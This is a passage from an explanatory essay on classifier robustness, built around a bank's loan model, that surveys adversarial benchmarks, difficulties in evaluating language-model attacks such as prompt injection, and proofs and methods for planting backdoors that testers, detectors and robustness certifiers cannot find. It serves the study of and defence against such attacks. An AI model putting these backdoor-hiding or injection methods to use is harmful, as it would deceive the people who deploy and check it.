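*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, deals with this by running the same set of attacks on every model and inviting outsiders to submit attacks adapted to a particular model. On its table for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, one model kept 75.28% accuracy under the standard attacks, which would have put it first. An adapted attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and it is now second. Another model's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. In 2025, researchers also found that language model defences that had held up against a fixed set of attacks mostly failed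 once attackers adapted to them.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

A bank might accept a more robust classifier only if it still served honest customers well. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict unavoidably, however much data one has. In their example, the right answer is +1 or −1, equally often. The classifier sees one strong clue, which matches the answer 95% of the time, and $d$ weak clues. Each weak clue is the answer multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

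Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ weak clues, each centred $\eta = 0.03$ on the right side of zero. A single weak clue is barely better than a coin toss, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An adversary who may shift every clue by 0.06 can move the centre of each weak clue to 0.03 on the wrong side, so that the average has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn a +1 into a −1.

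No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong clue is right with probability $p$, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures are not like this. They measured the distance between categories in four image collections. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, even the most similar pair of CIFAR-10 training photographs from different categories differ by 0.21 in some pixel, while the adversary may usually change each pixel by only 0.031. If all categories are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest category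 stays right under any change smaller than $r$, because the changed picture is still less than $r$ from its own category and more than $r$ from every other. Perfect accuracy and perfect robustness to such changes are then possible together, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to such tasks but comes from current training methods.

Building their classifier would require knowing where every possible picture in every category lies, which no training set shows. The networks they trained lost ordinary accuracy when they were made robust. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% ordinary accuracy and 0% under attack, while adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its training pictures right, so its problem was generalizing to new ones. Randomly switching off parts of the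 network during training, a standard remedy, narrowed the gap. On photographs of house numbers, one robust method with this remedy reached 95.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training.

The measurements were also made on pictures, but loan applicants are not separated, because two people can submit identical forms when only one of them will repay. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the bank. A classifier that adds up many weak clues, including some that applicants can slightly change, looks closer to the 2018 example.

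Since then, both kinds of accuracy have risen together on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained model from 2018 has 87.14% ordinary and 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The top model has 93.68% and 73.71%, and the ordinarily trained model at the bottom has 94.78% and 0%. The newest entries date from 2024. These figures suggest that making a model robust now lowers its ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point.

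Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, thinks the loss of ordinary accuracy is larger, because much more accurate undefended models exist. He compared all 186 defended models on the leaderboard with several undefended ones. In the table, "same design" covers only the defended models for which he found the ordinary accuracy of an undefended model with a matching architecture. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, and ImageNet has a thousand. The attacker on ImageNet may change each pixel by only half as much as attackers on the other datasets.

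| Image collection | Leading defended model: ordinary accuracy | Same model: robust accuracy | Best undefended model: ordinary accuracy | Average cost of defence, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR figures for defended models come from RobustBench and the rest from Bunzel, whose ImageNet figure for robust accuracy reflects the standard attacks alone. The averages include old and weak defences, so they overstate the accuracy a buyer would lose today by choosing the best one. Small improvements continue. *Generalist++* (2025) raised one ImageNet model's ordinary accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5%, compared with standard adversarial training, and its robust accuracy by almost a point. The loss of ordinary accuracy in image models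 has fallen a lot, which so far supports Yang and colleagues' view that it is not fixed. Bunzel lists one defended ImageNet model that is 0.4 points more accurate than an undefended network of the same design, although every defended ImageNet model listed is at least 9.5 points behind the best undefended one. On CIFAR-100, the smallest gap between defended and undefended models of the same design is 6.9 points.

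Following Goodfellow's advice, a buyer can work out how common attacks must be to justify a defended model's lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who follows these rules. On CIFAR-10, the top defended model scores 1.1 points lower than the leaderboard's undefended model on ordinary inputs and 73.7 points higher on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall if $q$ is above about 1.5%. Compared with the best undefended model, the threshold is about 7.3%, assuming that attacks always succeed against that model too. For a photo-sorting app, $q$ would probably be below both thresholds. It might well be above them for a system that attackers can make money from, though those attackers would be unlikely to keep to the 8/255 limit.

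### When the formula loses its terms

The formula for robust error requires a way to recognise a mistake ($\ell$), a list of permitted inputs ($B$) and test cases that represent the population. Rando and colleagues argue that none of these is still well defined for large language models.

A model that labels a cat as a dog has plainly made a mistake, but an attacker who targets a chatbot usually wants it to write something harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of that. Testers commonly ask another language model to judge, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, as a success for the attacker. People without expertise are not much better at judging, since they can't tell whether a set of instructions for a bomb would work.

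Limiting how much an attacker could change a photograph made sense because the right answer depended on the picture, so swapping a cat for a dog would not be an attack. Chatbot developers want certain outputs never to appear, whatever the user types. The attacker therefore has no original input to stay close to, and testers almost always allow any text. Some successful attacks are trivial, as when a user asks the model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied. Researchers also study attackers who retrain the model or delete parts of it.

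It is hard to know whether test data were really held out, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text, full of duplicates and near-duplicates, and rarely disclose what it contained. Rando and colleagues raise this problem mainly when discussing privacy and attempts to make a model forget something. But it also undermines ordinary test scores, which are sound estimates only if the test set is independent of the model.

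Some researchers think language models have made the problem easier, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to be right about every picture. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Others say newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see barely any improvement against the worst ones.

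Much of the difficulty comes from using a model for everything, rather than from its being a language model. If the bank had a language model read applications and answer "approve" or "refuse", a wrong approval would be as easy to define as before. Rando and colleagues say that success is often clear in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model will read. If the attacker wants the model to send an unauthorised email, a tester can check whether the model sent it. The range of possible attacks is still vast, so they recommend that scientific work focus on narrow problems with formal rules. The bank could do the same by claiming a maximum error rate when applicants may add 200 words of their choice to an otherwise truthful form. Real applicants might do other things, but a tester who found enough successful 200-word additions could disprove the claim.

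## Backdoors that no test can find

Hiring a better tester would not help a bank find some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Their proofs rely on an exact definition of "undetectable" and on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. How strong a guarantee the proofs provide depends on what the tester is allowed to examine.

### Training, activation and the key

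Write $h$ for a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ for one from backdoored training on the same population, which also produces the key. Activation, the procedure that uses the key, turns an input $x$ into a new input $x'$. If $+1$ stands for an approval and $-1$ for a refusal, backdoored training and activation form a backdoor when, for every input that the backdoor covers,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

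Here $\gamma$ is the largest change allowed, under a chosen measure such as the number of entries that differ. All the procedures must be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, a number that sets the level of security. You can think of $n$ as the length of the key.

So far nothing stops the bank from finding the backdoor. Undetectability is a separate condition. Let $T$ be a tester who examines a classifier and outputs 1 to accuse it of having a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

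$$\big|\Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \;\text{ is negligible}$$

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. A tester who accuses 3% of honestly trained classifiers will accuse almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones, so the accusation is worthless as evidence. These probabilities are over many training runs, so undetectability is strictly a property of the method that produces classifiers, not of the single classifier that Snoogle delivers.

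Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. A black-box tester can only submit applications and read the decisions, like a bank whose supplier runs the classifier on its own servers. A white-box tester receives the complete classifier, including every weight. A backdoor that escapes all efficient white-box testers also escapes the black-box ones. (In much of the literature on attacks, these two terms describe the attacker's access. Here they describe the detector's.)

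Snoogle would also worry that its customers might learn the trick and resell it. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if watching it at work does not help anyone use it. Their formal definition compares a person who has only the classifier with a second person who can also send Snoogle many applications of their choice and get back altered versions that flip the decision. Both try to produce two similar applications that get opposite decisions, and the second person may not hand in an altered application that came from Snoogle. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the first's. The definition compares the two because the classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find, and no backdoor could prevent that.

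### A signature inside the application

One construction works for any classifier whose inputs are long enough. It uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from the right company. The company keeps a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. It can use the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits, for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient forger can produce a new valid pair of message and signature, except with negligible probability, even after seeing signatures on many messages of the forger's choice.

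Snoogle trains an honest classifier $h$ and generates the two keys. It reads each application as a string of bits with three parts: a long part $w$, a single bit $y$, and a part $\sigma$ that is as long as a signature. Then it delivers the classifier

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

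The network contains the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To get a customer approved, Snoogle sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w, y)$ and replaces $\sigma$ with the signature.

Signatures are commonly 512 bits long, and holding one takes about 154 decimal digits. The loan story is therefore a simplification, because the man's request for 15,037 has too few digits to carry a signature. The construction suits larger inputs, such as a photograph or a form with many entries whose exact values nobody checks.

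The proof turns a successful tester into a forger. Suppose some efficient tester could find an application on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ disagree. A forger who knows the verification key but not the signing key can still train an honest classifier, build $\tilde h$ around the verification key, and give $\tilde h$ to the tester. The two classifiers disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so any disagreement the tester finds gives the forger a forged signature. The forger therefore succeeds exactly as often as the tester does. Efficient forgers almost never succeed, so efficient testers almost never do either, even if they read every weight.

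The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the honest and backdoored classifiers give identical answers until a tester happens to submit an application with a valid signature.

The proof also shows why the backdoored model does well on the bank's accuracy test. The error rates of $h$ and $\tilde h$ can differ by no more than the share of ordinary applications that contain a valid signature by chance. That share must be negligible, because otherwise anyone could forge signatures by collecting ordinary applications.

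A tester who can read the weights might well detect the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the part of the network that checks signatures. The bank would then know that its classifier has a backdoor but still be unable to produce even one application that triggers it.

The signature also stops customers from reselling the trick. Suppose a customer has seen many altered applications and makes a new one. If it contains a valid signature, the customer has forged it, which is practically impossible. If it doesn't, it is an ordinary adversarial example, and the customer could have found it without Snoogle. They could generate a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into the classifier in place of Snoogle's, and answer their own requests for altered applications. They would learn as much from this imitation as from the real service.

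### Tampering only with the random numbers

The other main construction hides the backdoor from white-box testers. It applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of "random features". Feature number $i$ of an input $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from the bell curve, $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The classifier approves if the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \phi_i(x)$ is positive. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The random numbers stay as they were at the start.

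Snoogle picks a secret list $s$, which is the backdoor key. It then draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like the bell curve, except that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ always lies extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Everything else in the training is honest. To use the backdoor, Snoogle adds $s$ to the input. Each cosine then moves on by some number of full turns plus half a turn, and half a turn reverses its sign:

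$$\phi_i(x + s) \approx -\phi_i(x)$$

All the features change sign together, so the weighted sum does too, and the decision flips. (The argument needs the sum not to be too close to zero in the first place.)

In many dimensions, the tampered lists lie in thin parallel sheets, so cryptographers call them "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows the direction of $s$ can see the sheets at once, but from any other direction the lists look like ordinary random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues build on a 2021 result by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, who showed that telling pancakes from true noise is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a high-dimensional space. The rest of the proof again shows how a tester could be used to solve the hard problem. Given lists of unknown origin, one finishes the training with them and passes the classifier to the tester.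 A tester that could recognise backdoored classifiers would therefore also distinguish pancakes from noise.

Snoogle could plant this backdoor even if a bank chose the data and the algorithm and Snoogle proved that it ran exactly that algorithm on that data, provided that Snoogle supplied the random numbers.

The backdoor's weakness is that Snoogle activates it by adding the same $s$ to every input. A customer who has both an original application and its altered version can subtract one from the other to find the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training method allows a backdoor that is both non-replicable and hidden from white-box testers.

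### Certificates of robustness

Undetectable backdoors limit what robustness certificates can do. A robustness certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input will alter a classifier's decision. Some programs examine a classifier and try to produce such a proof, which seems to offer a guarantee that a search for attacks can't.

Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone has an undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored classifiers fail near every input, but no efficient program can distinguish them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that approves 90% of the robust classifiers will therefore also approve about 90% of the backdoored ones. It can avoid approving any backdoored classifier only by rejecting nearly all the robust ones.

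The signature backdoor works with every training method, so the argument applies to any certifier that only submits queries. It might not apply to a white-box certifier, which reads the weights and could see the signature check. Extending the argument to white-box certifiers requires a robust training method that also has a white-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues hoped that random features might come close to meeting this requirement, and cited some evidence that such networks resist attacks.

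Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, in the random-features construction, somebody without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives the key holder no advantage. The same attack must work about equally well on honestly trained random-features networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Those honest networks are therefore not robust, so they can't serve as the good twins in the argument about white-box certifiers. The argument's conclusion still holds for any robust training method that has a white-box undetectable backdoor, but random features are not an example.

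### Distant inputs that look alike

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that gives its holder a real advantage. Their backdoor makes a model give almost the same output for two very different inputs, whereas Snoogle's makes it give different outputs for two similar inputs.

Suppose the bank checks customers' identity with a model that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Two photographs count as the same person if their lists are close. Someone with the key could add a secret pattern to a customer's photograph so strongly that no clerk would recognise the face, and the photograph would still match the customer. They could not use the key to make a chosen stranger match the customer, because it works only for changes along that one pattern.

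The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints. First, the network begins by multiplying the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a matrix of random numbers drawn from the bell curve. This compresses the input to $m$ numbers, and training never changes the matrix. Second, the later layers roughly preserve the distances between points. Third, the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

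Random compression is a standard way to shrink data, and digital data consists of whole numbers, but the constraint on the later layers is harder to meet. A classifier normally ends by reducing many numbers to a few categories, which squeezes distant points together, so the theorem does not cover ordinary classifiers like the bank's. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues worked with models that output long lists of numbers.

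To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret list $z$ of random $+1$s and $-1$s, then draws the random matrix $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Since $A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$ for every $x$, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x + z$ as for $x$.

An honestly drawn matrix almost certainly has secret lists of this kind too, which is why the tampering leaves so little trace. No efficient method is known for finding such a list, so Snoogle's advantage would be that it already knows one. The bound on detection holds even for testers with unlimited computing power and access to every weight, so Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable.

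They measure the holder's advantage by the backdoor strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output gap an efficient outsider can produce}}{\text{largest output gap between } x \text{ and } x + z}$$

The outsider may choose any two different inputs. A strength of 1 or less means that the key is useless, as in the random-features construction. The theorem puts the strength at no less than about

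$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. It also limits the advantage of any tester to about $\sqrt{m/n}$. Both figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors. If a network compresses 100,000 numbers to 1,000, the strength is around $10^{26}$ divided by $\beta$, and a tester who has to guess between an honest and a backdoored model, each equally likely, is right about 55% of the time at best. That is a weaker kind of hiding than "negligible", and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can indeed gain an advantage of roughly this size.

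The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network compressed each picture from 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using those numbers was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the constraints and still be of some use. In the example shown, adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output much less than replacing it with a picture of another ankle boot did.

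The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. With sizes of 784 and 256, the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even before dividing by $\beta$, and the limit on a tester's advantage is about 0.57. Another experiment tried to measure strength directly on a single layer that compressed 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30. Three methods of searching without the key produced gaps of 0.03 at best, while the key holder's planted list gave gaps of a few ten-billionths, smaller by a factor of at least 180 million. But the trainer had made $Az$ so small here that the statistical guarantee no longer applies. A standard check for bell-curve data found nothing odd, and Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient testers would still fail to notice the backdoor, though they have not proved it.

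Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use. A trainer can prove that they made the model by revealing $z$, because nobody else could have found $z$.

### Image classifiers and language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to the ones people use. Anyone can upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face, and the paper describes how a malicious uploader could plant a backdoor in an image classifier that is already trained. The attacker finds a faint pattern to serve as the trigger, then shifts some weights in the final layers along a secret direction, so that the trigger pushes any picture towards a category of the attacker's choice. Finally, the attacker adds random noise to the altered weights to hide the shift.

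To find the shift, a tester has to solve Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random points is spread equally in all directions or slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Statisticians believe no efficient method can do this when the extra spread is small enough.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the type of network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores 0. The classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy would notice the larger losses.

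The guarantee is weaker than it first appears. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a backdoored model with what honest training would have produced. Choudhary and colleagues compare it with a copy of the original classifier that has only had noise added. They argue that a fair detector must accept such copies because they make the same decisions as the original. That is reasonable, but a buyer with the original weights would see that someone had changed them and could refuse the model for that reason alone. And if the noisy copies keep the original's accuracy, an eight-point loss would itself reveal the backdoor. The proof applies as the layers grow very large, so a network of ordinary size could still show such a loss.

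For language models, the proofs are much further from practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe 2024 work by Kalavasis and colleagues that showed, in theory, how to plant undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. Known methods are far too slow to use. The proof also requires the models without backdoors to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary training does not produce.

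In all this work, the researchers either planted the backdoors themselves or proved that somebody could. None of them found one in a model that a company had deployed. The results therefore show that such backdoors can exist, but not how common they are. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare, since testing would not have revealed a well-made backdoor of this kind.

### The cryptographic announcement of December 2026

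The proofs would be much weaker if the problems they assume are hard turned out to be easy. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. Whether the weaknesses matter for backdoors depends on what each construction assumes.

| Construction | Models it covers | Testers who fail | What has to be hard |
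|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Efficient testers who only submit queries | Forging signatures |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Networks with one layer of random features | Efficient testers who see every weight | Finding short vectors in lattices |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Networks that meet the three constraints | All testers, apart from a small advantage | Lattice problems, to keep outsiders from matching the key |
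| Noise over a secret direction (Choudhary and colleagues) | Finished image classifiers | Efficient testers who see every weight | Sparse PCA |

The signature construction works with any unforgeable signature scheme. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on those functions. If the new weaknesses broke the scheme inside a classifier that Snoogle had already sold, anyone able to forge signatures could use the backdoor. Snoogle could use another scheme in its next product. Anthropic and OpenAI state that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which include signature schemes.

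Anthropic had published separate results about lattices a few weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, describes a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks other findings in the same papers strengthen the case for relying on these lattices. The backdoor proofs depend on unstructured lattices, because they assume that problems about arbitrary lattices are hard. The two companies say the weaknesses announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers.

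On the public evidence, the announcement doesn't refute the assumptions about signatures and lattices, but outsiders can't fully confirm this while the details remain secret. Neither statement mentions Sparse PCA.

### No detector for every backdoor

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on backdoor detection without relying on cryptography. It considers an attacker who replaces some of the training data with poisoned examples before somebody trains a model in the normal way. In a well-known case, researchers made a model misread stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a sticky note on them.

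A buyer would usually have only the finished model and a few clean examples. Pichler and colleagues give the detector all the training data and exact knowledge of what clean data looks like. Even so, they show that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, every detector does no better than tossing a coin on some combination of clean data and backdoor.

With a finite number $|\mathcal{X}|$ of possible examples, universal detection requires a training set of at least about

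$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the detector's permitted error rate and $\beta$ (unrelated to the distortion above) says how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. Take $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 0.1$. For a loan form with ten entries, ten possible answers to each, and a record of whether the borrower repaid, the minimum is about 68,000 loans. A large lender has that many. With fifteen entries it is about 21 million, and for greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels it is more than $10^{943}$.

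Goldwasser and colleagues describe a cryptographic backdoor that defeats every efficient detector. Pichler and colleagues show a different kind of impossibility, in which each detector has some backdoor that defeats it, even with unlimited computing time, but a different detector might catch that backdoor easily. In their toy example, the detector examines the data from one fixed angle. An attacker who knows the angle poisons about half the data and moves the poisoned points so that the overall pattern looks the same from that angle. The detector misses the change, though it could be visible from another angle.

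As Pichler and colleagues stress, detection can still succeed against particular attackers. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that Choudhary and colleagues evaded, is effective against triggers confined to a small patch but can miss triggers spread over the whole picture. A claim that a detector is good therefore has to specify the adversary, as does a claim that a model is good.

Evaluations of backdoor detectors should also report how often the detector flags clean models. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published work on defences gives results only for backdoored models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag about 51, and about 50 of those will be clean.

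## Whether a hidden exploit counts against the model itself

The bank's security officer calls a classifier with a backdoor a bad classifier, even if no test could find the backdoor. The lending manager thinks this blames the classifier for what other people might do. The officer argues as follows:

1. A model is good for a purpose only if it serves that purpose reliably in the circumstances of use.
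2. Those circumstances can include someone who has a backdoor key and a motive to use it.
3. In those circumstances, the model fails.
4. So the model is not good for that purpose.

The demand for reliability is close to Parker's definition of adequacy in a type of use. It is also hard to deny that the model fails. The relevant purpose is the bank's, and approving a man who cannot repay does not serve it, even though the classifier does what Snoogle designed it to do. The claim about circumstances is the weak part of the argument.

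### The key holder as a circumstance

Some applicants always try to cheat lenders, so coping with them is part of the classifier's job. The manager might object that Snoogle's customers are misusing the classifier, and that nobody judges a car by how it drives after sabotage. But the user is the bank, which runs the classifier on the man's application exactly as it does on everyone else's, and nobody tampers with the classifier after delivery.

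A better objection is that the circumstances can include almost anything. A burglar could swap the bank's computer for another one, or a clerk could take bribes. If every possible circumstance counted, no model would be good for any purpose. The officer therefore needs to claim that a key holder is present, or at least likely enough to matter.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Snoogle will start selling approvals next year, which would raise the classifier's error rate from 5% to 15%. The expected error rate is then 5.1%. Suppose also that the bank calls a model reliable if it has at least a 95% chance of keeping its error rate below 6%. The classifier meets that standard because its chance is 99%, so the officer's conclusion does not follow from the premises.

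The 1% figure is unreliable, however, because it depends on whether Snoogle decides to sell approvals, which becomes more tempting if the bank raises its maximum loan. The bank has no record of similar decisions from which to estimate the chance. So it must either guess how likely people are to attack or consider only what they are able to do.

### Three ways of counting failures

One can judge a model by its average behaviour, by its behaviour on every possible input, or by its behaviour on the inputs that some actual party can find. For a party $p$, let $F_p(X)$ be the set of forms that $p$ could find and submit in place of an honest form $X$, including $X$ itself. The error rate when $p$ attacks is

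$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in F_p(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y)\Big]$$

If $p$ can find only the honest form, this is the expected error, which is all the average account uses. If $p$ can find every permitted form, it is the robust error, which the worst-case account uses. The findable-input account uses the set $p$ can actually find, given $p$'s knowledge, time and computing power, regardless of whether $p$ wants to attack.

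The table applies the three accounts to models that do well on ordinary test data.

| Case | Average account | Worst-case account | Findable-input account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models have identical weights, and one trainer kept a key | Both good | Both bad | Both bad wherever the key holder can submit inputs |
| The trainer destroys the only key | Good | Bad | Good |
| An honest model fails on inputs that nobody can compute | Good | Bad | Good |
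| Someone publishes the key | Good until altered inputs arrive | Bad | Bad |
| The trainer uses the key only to prove ownership | Good | Bad | Bad against the trainer |

### Two identical models

Suppose two companies each train a model to check customers' identity from photographs. One trains its model honestly, but the other, Snoogle, plants a backdoor and keeps the key. By luck, the two models end up with identical weights. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that honest and backdoored training of such networks draw weights from almost the same distribution, so this coincidence is possible.

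Snoogle's model and the honest company's model are equally vulnerable to the key, because the key is a pattern that exploits the weights and both models have the same weights. Which bank has a problem depends on where Snoogle can submit photographs. If it can submit them only to a bank that bought from the honest company, that bank has the problem and Snoogle's own customer does not. Under the findable-input account, a model is therefore judged as used at a particular bank, and its history matters only because it affects who has a key.

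David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) supports treating the two models alike. Lewis holds that if two things are exact duplicates in themselves and obey the same laws of nature, they are disposed to behave in the same ways. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to annoy because he has a very big brother. Lewis attributes the disposition that protects Willie to the brother. Similarly, both models have the same weakness, and the readiness to exploit it belongs to Snoogle.

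Lewis's paper is mainly about dispositions that vanish when tested, which he calls finkish. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to stop it breaking if anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is as fragile as every other glass from the same production line. Similarly, suppose a thief steals Snoogle's key, but Snoogle runs the model on its own servers and reliably replaces it with another whenever an altered photograph arrives. The model is good by the findable-input account, because nobody can get a wrong answer. On Lewis's view, the model still has the weakness and only the service around it is good. The bank would lose that protection if it moved the model to its own computers.

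Lewis assumes that dispositions depend only on the thing itself, but whether something is vulnerable can also depend on its surroundings. A castle can become vulnerable when its enemies acquire cannon, although its walls have not changed. The officer doesn't need to settle this issue, because adequacy for a purpose clearly depends on users and circumstances. A model can be adequate for one bank while an identical model is inadequate for another.

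### Failing inputs that nobody can find

The honest company's model would fail on some inputs even if Snoogle had never existed, because honestly trained networks of this kind almost certainly contain secret patterns too. These inputs are not exploits until somebody can find them, but the model still counts as bad under the worst-case account.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, give an example in which the worst-case and findable-input accounts differ widely. They start with a classifier that small changes to the input can fool. In their version of the task, every input comes with a short digital signature on its contents, and the classifier refuses to answer if the signature is invalid. For a loan form, an employer might sign the applicant's details. Anyone who alters those details needs a new signature, which an attacker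 with limited computing power cannot forge. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked.

In the full construction, each input also carries its own verification key, so the classifier doesn't need to know any key in advance. An attacker might try to replace that key with one of their own. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the key so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

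Suppose the original classifier is wrong about 1% of honest inputs, and an attacker can fool it on 90%. The new classifier is wrong at most about 1% of the time against any realistic attacker, and about 90% of the time against an unlimited one. Garg and colleagues also constructed a classifier that always has to answer yes or no. Its error rate is almost zero against realistic attackers and about 50%, or chance level, against unlimited ones.

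The worst-case account treats such a classifier like one that any applicant could fool. That seems wrong, because the same reasoning would rule out most encryption. As Garg and colleagues note, no method that uses a short key to encrypt much longer messages is secure against unlimited computing power, yet people reasonably rely on such methods. The worst-case account has the advantage of needing no assumptions about what attackers can compute. If a seller can prove that no permitted input makes a model fail, the buyer need not worry about who holds a key.

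The findable-input account does need such assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove that a substantial gap between realistic and unlimited attackers can exist only if some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Any guarantee of this kind therefore depends on some problem being hard to solve, and a new algorithm could overturn it. Their example is a task they designed for the purpose, and they leave open whether practical tasks, such as classifying images, allow the same gap.

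A backdoored model is in a similar position once its key is destroyed. Suppose Snoogle plants the signature backdoor and then deletes every copy of the signing key. The network still checks for signatures, and the inputs that would activate the backdoor still exist, but nobody can produce one. On the findable-input account, deleting the key makes the classifier good, even though nothing at the bank has changed. A house also becomes safer when a burglar loses his copy of the front-door key, so this result is less odd than it sounds.

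More seriously, the bank can't check that every copy of the key has been deleted, because copying a key leaves the original in place. The findable-input account may be right about this case, but the bank couldn't know that. In the random-features construction, deleting the key would achieve nothing, because outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### The day the key becomes public

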